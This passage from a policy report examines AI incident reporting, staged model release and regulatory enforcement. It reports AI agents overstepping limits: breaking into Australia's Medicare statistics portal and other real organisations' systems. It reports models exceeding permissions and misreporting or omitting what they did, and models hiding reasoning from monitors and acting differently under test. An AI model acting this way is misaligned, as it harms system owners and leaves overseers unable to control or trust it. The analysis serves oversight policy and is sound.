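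A narrow definition keeps the number of notices manageable. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs, and an office that was notified of every odd action would soon stop reading the notices. A better definition could still be fairly short, covering any unauthorised access to a system outside the test and any tampering with the developer's logs or monitoring. Staff can usually recognise these events on the day they find them, but they would need a lawyer to decide whether an event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers could count failed attempts and other near misses in the quarterly summary.

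A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't push developers to discover incidents sooner. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incidents, but once it began searching its records, it identified all three by the next day. Requiring developers to search their logs within a week of each test therefore looks feasible, at least for companies with good automated tools, and would reduce their incentive not to look.

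### The Medicare portal

The incident that did most to change a government's policy caused little physical or financial damage. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June in California, early in the morning of 19 June in Australia, the agent then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare.

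The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. The portal holds aggregate statistics, so there was little private information to take. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent also contacted two state government websites, and that ministers described its dealings with the other sites as normal use of public information. That description seems too generous because, according to a later account, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute.

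OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but the company did not tell Services Australia for another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts is sensible but need not delay a first warning. Both state laws allow a developer to amend its report when it learns more. By August, OpenAI could presumably have told the agency which server the agent had entered and how.

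The company also chose a poor channel, emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The message arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and Services Australia noticed it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the incident until 19 September.

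A legal deadline for OpenAI would have shortened only part of this delay. Nine days passed inside the Australian government, partly because staff classed the incident as low-impact and partly because they did not think to tell the AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked. A reporting duty also needs government staff who can receive reports at any hour and know whom to call.

Officials also had reasons to keep the matter quiet. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. He may have wanted to finish checking the system first, but the agency also had reason to be embarrassed about its outdated portal. If the developer and the victim can agree to delay publication indefinitely, the public may never hear of an incident.

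### Australia's Rapid Review

On 24 September the Australian government published the terms for an urgent review of how it had prepared for and handled the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet would lead the review, according to its *Terms of Reference*, and advise on reporting duties, information sharing within government, AI companies' obligations, whether existing offences and penalties were adequate, and the protection of government networks.

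Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but published neither the review's findings nor the report itself. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the reviewers concluded about the delay or who they thought was responsible. Ministers did call the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

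Recommendation 3 is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Such reporting would cover conduct that California's definition leaves out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the recommendation more firmly, telling reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. The government has since committed to mandatory reporting and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law on reporting breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to report them.

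Recommendation 4 is to explore legal protections for people who promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities may use voluntarily reported information against the organisation that supplied it. Extending these to AI companies would make early reports more likely, but overly broad protection could let a negligent company escape punishment by reporting itself. The government could limit the protection to the contents of the report and leave investigators free to use evidence they find elsewhere.

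Under Recommendation 8, which concerns criminal law, government departments are to consider penalties for egregious breaches of the rules and a possible offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, states that OpenAI's agent broke no current law and that the Australian Federal Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the access was legal, and the deputy prime minister had earlier said that the case raised questions about its legality.

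The promised law would apply to frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. It would require them to maintain security during development as well as deployment, so it could cover models that nobody outside the company can use. But the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has yet to define a frontier AI company or a notifiable incident, or to say what "rapidly" means. When reporters asked Albanese whether the new rules would have covered the Medicare incident, he did not answer directly. If notifiable incidents are defined by serious harm, the rules would probably exclude it.

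### Dangerous details

Public reports should leave out some facts, at least for a time. A working method for breaking into a server helps attackers until the owner fixes the flaw. The Medicare portal stayed online for five days after OpenAI's email, so a detailed public post on 10 September could have led others to the same flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His figures, which HeadTopics reports without a source, are a reason to delay publication and an even better reason to warn the owner quickly.

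A dangerous result in biology can remain dangerous much longer than a software flaw, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed the way an engineer patches a server. If a model produces a workable method for making a pathogen more contagious, the developer should give it only to the few officials and specialists who have to assess it.

Victims may also have a legitimate interest in privacy. Anthropic did not name the companies its models had entered, and it initially withheld most of the transcripts to protect those companies. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was arranging for METR to read all of them. This compromise is reasonable because an outside reviewer can check whether the public account leaves out anything important.

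Secrecy can also protect the developer from embarrassment. Forlini found OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier, which included specific code and evidence from its systems. If Hugging Face could safely publish that much, security was probably not the reason for all of OpenAI's omissions. California and New York require a developer who redacts a transparency report to describe what it removed and why. The same rule would suit public incident reports, which neither state currently requires.

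Even in a dangerous field, a developer can usually publish the ability it tested, the number of attempts and successes, the safeguards that were off, the time allowed, and the decision that followed. For an incident, it can add when the event began, when staff noticed it, how many organisations were affected, whether the agent got in through an unknown flaw or a configuration error, and what has changed since, none of which would help someone repeat the attack.

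A developer could warn the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of identifying it, send the regulator a first report within 72 hours, and publish an account once the owner has repaired the flaw, or after 30 days if it has not. Only the regulator should be able to extend the 30 days, and it should have to record its reasons. Under this timetable, Services Australia would have received a warning about the Medicare portal by 13 August, and the public would have had an account by mid-September.

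## Releasing a capability in stages

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still not know what will happen once millions of people use it. Releasing the model in stages restores some of the separation between testing and full use that AI otherwise lacks. The first users do real work with the model, so they can cause real harm, but there are few of them and the developer can still withdraw it. A stage is useful only if the developer can learn something from it in time to act.

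### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It first published a small version with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between these releases OpenAI looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

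OpenAI could not take back any version it had published, so at each step it could only decide whether to release the next size up. Staged release helps if a weaker version gives some warning of what a stronger one will do, and only while nobody else can build the stronger one. In August 2019 two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

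Toby Shevlane described a different approach in *Structured Access*, published in 2022. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and offers the model as a service, which limits what people can do with it and how much they can learn about how it was built. The developer can give users different permissions, tighten them later or revoke a user's access. But researchers can study only what the service exposes, and every user depends on the developer's decisions.

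In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, ranked ways of releasing a model by openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Her scale has six levels: fully closed, gradual release, use on the developer's own site, access for other companies' software, downloadable weights and fully open. More open release lets more outsiders find flaws and adapt the model, but gives the developer less control over misuse. By 2026 developers were setting different levels of access for different abilities of the same model.

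### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a "gated research preview" for defenders. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's reason, that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, pointing to the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including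 some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic's condition for moving to the next stage was vague. According to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, Anthropic did not plan to make the preview generally available, but its eventual goal was "to enable our users to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had planned the release for February and had delayed wide access by four months to build protections against misuse.

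In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. It then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to roll back access on national security grounds, and the company suspended public use, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later officials partly reversed the order and allowed more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5. Few developers have had to move back a stage so quickly, and Anthropic could do so only because it had never released the weights.

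Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work, because the skill that helps a defender fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Verified users get the same models with fewer blocks. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a forum summary, the lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and is open to individuals. The second covers simulated attacks on a client's systems and is open only to organisations. Identity checks and security requirements become stricter with each tier, and everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data.

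The public and restricted versions now share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when someone asks the public version, Fable 5.2, for help with a risky cyber task, an automated filter blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Only this software filter separates the two stages of release. Anthropic can therefore correct the boundary quickly, but a user who gets around the filter reaches the restricted capability without approval. Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says that the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that the old filter blocked a lot of harmless work.

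### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI's rules gave it a more definite reason to stop. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for grading dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold. In one expert-led assessment, the model built a chain of attacks that let it run commands on a computer after the browser opened a single file.

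OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, including staff access to the model, while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation that tests whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, and that can block the model before internal use. METR had asked for something similar in 2025.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for defenders, came first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cyber work, a small group of alpha testers had access first, and users of Daybreak Blue, the part of the programme for defensive work, were to follow.

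To release the model at all, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI gave no comparable figure for expanding access from the alpha testers to Daybreak Blue, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the second group out.

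Outside tests were less favourable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation. The two results are compatible because the tests used different temptations, but a developer that relied only on its own tests would have been too confident.

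OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those two points. A deliberate improvement in the model's persistence may have been part of the cause. Mint reports that the model gave up less readily on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

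OpenAI stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the first public stage, so no outsider gained access through it. That did not in itself determine whether staff could use the model. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain called for safety inside and outside the company but reserved the "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users.

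About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default cyber limits so far that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Before expanding the model's use by its own engineers, OpenAI evaluated its behaviour and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks. Yet the accompanying safety report found that when the new model describes its work, it more often leaves out obstacles it ran into. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. The fault sounds similar to one of those that had kept 6.1 back. It may be milder, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without a published threshold.

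### Gene drives and self-driving cars

Other fields have written down their stages in advance. *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies, recommended a sequence of stages for testing organisms whose altered genes are designed to spread through a wild population. Researchers would start with preparation and laboratory work, move to small field studies behind physical or ecological barriers such as cages or remote islands, and then release the organisms in steps. Monitoring would continue after the last step. At each stage, somebody would decide from the evidence so far whether to continue, repeat the stage or stop.

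The difficult stage is the one between the laboratory and the open field, because a few escaped animals could be enough to start the spread. Noble and colleagues calculated in 2018 that standard gene drive designs were likely to invade most wild populations they reached, even from a small release. A small trial may therefore not stay small, and making it smaller would not help.

One option is to start with a weaker version instead of a smaller trial. In 2019, the research consortium Target Malaria released sterile modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, so that it could practise breeding, releasing and tracking them while the modification died out by itself. It released a second strain without a drive in August 2025, but the government halted the project later that month, before the consortium had reached the irreversible stage of releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive.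 The smaller versions of GPT-2, released before the full model, served a similar purpose. An AI developer could begin with a version that cannot run code or reach the internet, although testing it would not show what the full version will do.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without a driver, and deploying them. An applicant for driverless testing must certify, among other things, that the car can operate without a driver in the conditions the applicant specifies and that staff can communicate with it remotely. During testing, the company cannot charge the public for rides. A deployment permit limits the cars to specified roads, speeds and weather. Cruise's first deployment permit, issued in 2021, covered parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am at up to 30 miles an hour. A second agency,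 the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers for money.

In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over objections from city officials. Days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not initially seen video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, but later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about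 the crash.

When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it left the company's permit for testing with a safety driver in place. Because the permits were separate, the DMV could move Cruise back a stage without ending its research, which would have been harder with a single licence. The suspension also depended on an accident on a public street with witnesses, whereas an AI agent's misconduct may be recorded only in the developer's own logs.

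Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Draft rules that the state's DMV published in April 2025 would require 50,000 test miles in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. They would also let officials restrict a company's fleet, area or speed instead of suspending the company. The DMV has since revised the draft, so the figures in the final text may differ.

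A mileage requirement is clear, but it doesn't measure the risk of rare accidents. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. Fifty thousand miles is less than a five-thousandth of that. It is enough to reveal that a car brakes badly, but not that it kills slightly more often than human drivers do.

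### How large a stage has to be

AI developers have the same problem with rare failures. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests found that six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, ended in a break-in at a real organisation. If each run in a stage independently had this chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ.

| Runs in the stage | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance that staff notice one, if they spot half | Highest failure rate that a stage without failures leaves plausible |
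|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 2% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 35% | 19% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 99% | 88% | 1 in 33,000 |

The last column uses a common rule of thumb. If n runs produce no failures, and staff would have noticed any that occurred, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 70 times the rate in Anthropic's tests.

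A stage of 100,000 runs would probably expose the problem, but only by allowing about four break-ins. That may be acceptable if each break-in is minor and the developer repairs the damage. A developer should not use staged release to find out whether a model will help someone start an epidemic, so for the worst harms it has to rely on contained tests and forecasts before the first stage.

These percentages only illustrate the method. Four of the six runs came from one scenario, so the failures were not independent. Counting three incidents instead of six runs halves the rate to 1 in 47,000, and a stage of 100,000 runs then has an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one. Even that figure assumes the stage contains a similar variety of tasks. A developer who ran 50 scenarios 2,000 times each could reach 100,000 runs without including a scenario that triggers the failure, so a stage needs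 a minimum number of different tasks or users as well as a minimum number of runs.

The test runs also differ from customers' use. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its public models, which were off in these tests, would have blocked what happened. If so, such failures would be rarer among customers. But some members of the public will look for failures on purpose, whereas those in Anthropic's tests were accidental. Vetted security firms are unlikely to include many criminals, so a successful first stage with them would be decent evidence about accidents but poor evidence about misuse, which may begin only when anyone can sign up.

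Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected one more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This strengthens the case for a stage with real users. But staff must be able to see what happens in that stage, and OpenAI found this harder with Astra than with Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating thoughts into its visible reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests that pushed the model to hide. If they also hold in ordinary use, the realistic column of the table is the one in which staff notice only some of the failures.

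### What ends reversibility

A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without monitoring, change it and pass it on. They can also undo the safeguards built into the model. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Giving model weights to a few vetted people is not a dependable intermediate stage, because weights sent to 100 people are harder to withdraw than a hosted service with 100,000 users. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files publicly online.

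Open weights have benefits that a service cannot match. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company, and no developer can raise the price or withdraw it. These advantages looked more valuable to Europeans after the American order in June 2026, because the control that lets a developer stop misuse had also let the US government cut off European defenders. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to the preview, while some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept it.

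A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can still do most of the work in stages, by first running the model as a service and releasing smaller versions. But the decision to publish the weights should depend on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further for harm. Good results from a service with filters are weak evidence of that.

Other steps are harder to undo than they look. A rival with ordinary access to a restricted model can copy part of its ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Amodei's main worry, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, is that the copy would inherit dangerous abilities without the limits on them. An attack method that a user has saved keeps working after the developer closes the account, until someone fixes the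 flaw it exploits. Once a hospital or a bank has rebuilt its work around a model, withdrawing the model also causes damage, which gives the developer a reason to leave it running even if it is faulty.

### Who gets in first, and when the next group follows

Staged release favours whoever gets access first. When the first users are defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, everyone who relies on those systems may benefit, but the choice of defenders still matters. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members. The Indian software association Nasscom reportedly complained to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. The June expansion to more than 15 countries included India, but the American order then narrowed access again, and until October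 only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Publishing the criteria for access and allowing appeals would at least let companies find out why they had been refused, although access would remain unequal.

Commercial motives are harder to separate from caution. Restricting a model advertises its power, and the Glasswing partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell access to it. Customers of Claude Enterprise can also use Mythos 5.2 to scan their code without joining the verification programme, although it offers fewer functions than direct access. But Anthropic gave up four months of wide sales, by Amodei's account, and OpenAI shelved its new model the day before its annual developer conference. Marketing alone seems unlikely to explain either decision. Pressure to shorten stages also comes from customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good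 Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the gradual rollout of GPT-6 Astra frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

Rivals limit how long any stage can last. Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI began rolling out a model that could also find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. By then, withholding Mythos would have protected the public much less. This is a strong objection to staged release if the aim is to keep a capability out of circulation, which a single company can't do for long, but a weaker one if the aim is to give defenders a head start.

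With that head start, some participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many the owners have fixed, and it expects people's capacity to check the findings to become the bottleneck. Because a flaw remains dangerous until it is fixed, even if a defender found it first, the share of serious flaws fixed would be a better measure of when to widen access than the number found.

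The last criticism is that developers move from one stage to the next on a schedule. OpenAI announced that Astra's second group would follow within days, before anyone could know how the first group would fare. A short stage can include enough runs, since a few hundred organisations can easily start 100,000 in a week, but staff also need time to notice what went wrong. Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for about three months, and OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion into the Medicare portal 54 days after it happened. A stage of a few days can catch faults that monitors flag immediately, but it will miss those that take weeks or months to find.

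Conditions for the next stage could be simple enough to write into a registry entry. Marlpit AI, the fictional developer of the network test, might admit 50 security firms and promise not to open its model to paying customers until the firms had completed 100,000 monitored runs on at least 2,000 different tasks. It would then spend 30 days searching all the logs. If the model had gained unauthorised access to any outside system, it would go back to contained testing. Someone would have to justify these numbers, and a more dangerous model would need stricter ones. A developer can also waive conditions it sets for itself, which is one reason why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released.

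## Checking and enforcing the rules

A regulator deciding whether a model may move to the next stage depends on facts that the developer holds, and Kwon and Casper explain why the regulator can be unable to get them. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, demands information about it, and then judges whether the company has complied. With a model that never leaves the company, the regulator may be unable to complete the first step. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and who uses it, but the regulator often has no right to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

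The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal has this problem, because officials could demand code and weights only once they knew whom to ask. Kwon and Casper write that a company could run a highly capable internal model for years in breach of the bill, and the government would find out only if an employee reported it or the company released the model. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill as a first step in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

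### Finding the companies

A registration list like New York's solves part of the problem, but it will not include a company that believes or claims it is below the threshold. The list also doesn't cover internal models, so it can't reveal deployment that a company has labelled as research.

Tax authorities have a similar difficulty with undeclared income, and they get round it by making banks and employers report what they pay. An AI law could likewise require data-centre operators to name every customer who buys more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator could then ask those customers how much they used to train their largest model and who uses that model. It would need the right to ask any large buyer, because it cannot tell which ones the law covers until they answer. Answering would take a company that is not covered little time. Some developers own their data centres,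 so owners would have to report as well as sellers, as they did under the American order of 2023.

The choice of threshold also affects which developers the rules miss. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of one of the federal bills, mentions thresholds for computing power, revenue and expenditure. A spending threshold could catch the well-funded laboratory without revenue that New York's law misses. But the summary mentions only a power to raise the thresholds, and officials would need a power to lower them if better training methods made dangerous models cheaper to build.

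### What computing records show

Usage logs can expose a false label when the amount of use doesn't fit the stated purpose. Marlpit AI, the fictional developer from the sample registry entry, planned at most 1,100 runs of up to 8 hours each, or 8,800 hours of model use over four weeks. If 2,000 engineers each kept five copies of the model busy for an eight-hour day, they would use 80,000 hours in one day. An inspector comparing the logs with the entry would see the difference immediately.

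Most cases would be less obvious. A company could register a large research programme with a generous limit and do its ordinary coding under that registration. Logs show how much computing each account used, but an experiment on a training method can look identical to work on the next product. Logs are even less useful for finding small dangerous tests, because a few runs with an open internet connection would go unnoticed among billions of others.

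California may soon collect such records. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcaster who favours strict rules, describes recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. The legislature has not yet acted on them. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade the rules by relabelling their work.

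Companies are usually tempted to call their work research, but under a cap like this, a company close to the limit would prefer to call it product development. If a research exemption also applied, the regulator could compare the company's reports under the two rules and ask why it called a project research in one and product development in the other.

### Whistleblowers and evaluators inside the company

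The people running a "test" are the most likely to know that it has become routine work. According to Kwon and Casper, SB 53 requires large developers in California to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to provide monthly updates on the investigation. The law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An ordinary engineer who uses an unreleased model every day may fall outside that group, despite being the best witness to how much the team relies on the model. New York's RAISE Act had no equivalent protection when Kwon and Casper examined it. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new requirements, reports that Connecticut has since adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

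Legal protection doesn't remove the career risk of reporting. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, one of whom said they believed the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". This is one side's account of a dispute, but colleagues who hear it may well hesitate to report anything.

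Leaks to the press have sometimes revealed incidents that formal channels did not. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew of this weeks before the story came out in September but "kept it under wraps". A regulator who relied on such leaks would learn of some serious incidents months late and could not know how many others had stayed secret.

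An evaluator who works inside the company doesn't have to wait for somebody to take that risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November that independent evaluators should have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. With that access, an evaluator could read the engineers' messages, attend their meetings, see which tools they use and check the company's code archive. Kwon and Casper note that in 2025 Amodei said AI generated roughly 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic. If a company records which model wrote each change, anyone with access can see whether code from a supposed research model has ended up in a product.

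This makes embedded evaluators the best way to detect deployment labelled as research. They would also be well placed to hear of a warning like the one OpenAI's staff investigated in June, before managers decided to restart the tests. But evaluators who work with the same company's staff every day may start to share their view of what is normal, or hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators between companies and having them report directly to the regulator would help. The rules would also have to bar companies from choosing which teams evaluators may visit.

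### Auditors and inspectors

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The auditors will check whether developers comply with their own safety policies, according to *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an article covering the bill, SB 315, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it. Such an audit can catch a company that promised to assess every model before internal use and then skipped one. But if the policy exempts anything the company calls research, the auditor may have to confirm that the company followed it.

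Auditors also can't read everything. Suppose a company lists 200 research projects, and in 5 of them staff are really using a model for everyday product work. An auditor who picks 20 projects at random has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. With 60 projects the chance rises to 84 per cent. The auditor still has to recognise the problem, and can't pick a project that the company left off the list. Auditors would do better to start with the projects that use the most computing power for running models, because the computing power needed for everyday work at scale is hard to hide.

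Who pays the evaluator also matters. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out the most blatant form of influence, but a developer could still switch to a more lenient firm the following year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and collecting their fees from the industry.

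A government could also run the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

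Inspections are better at checking containment than at detecting relabelling. An inspector who arrives unannounced can try to open a web page from inside the test environment, check that the monitors are running and ask the shift leader to stop a run. Such a visit could have found the open connections in Irregular's environment. It would reveal less about whether engineers had come to depend on a model, and a company could change the network settings the day after. Inspectors would therefore need to keep copies of the logs and compare them with later ones.

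### Penalties and powers in December 2026

From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation. Both laws apply their main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company that expects a new model to bring in billions would be unlikely to delay it to avoid them. It would probably worry more about a court order or damage to its reputation.

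Other laws may matter as much. Wiblin reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. A case like this is based on the harm, so the state may not need to prove whether the agents were in research or in deployment.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so (Article 92), and ask a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

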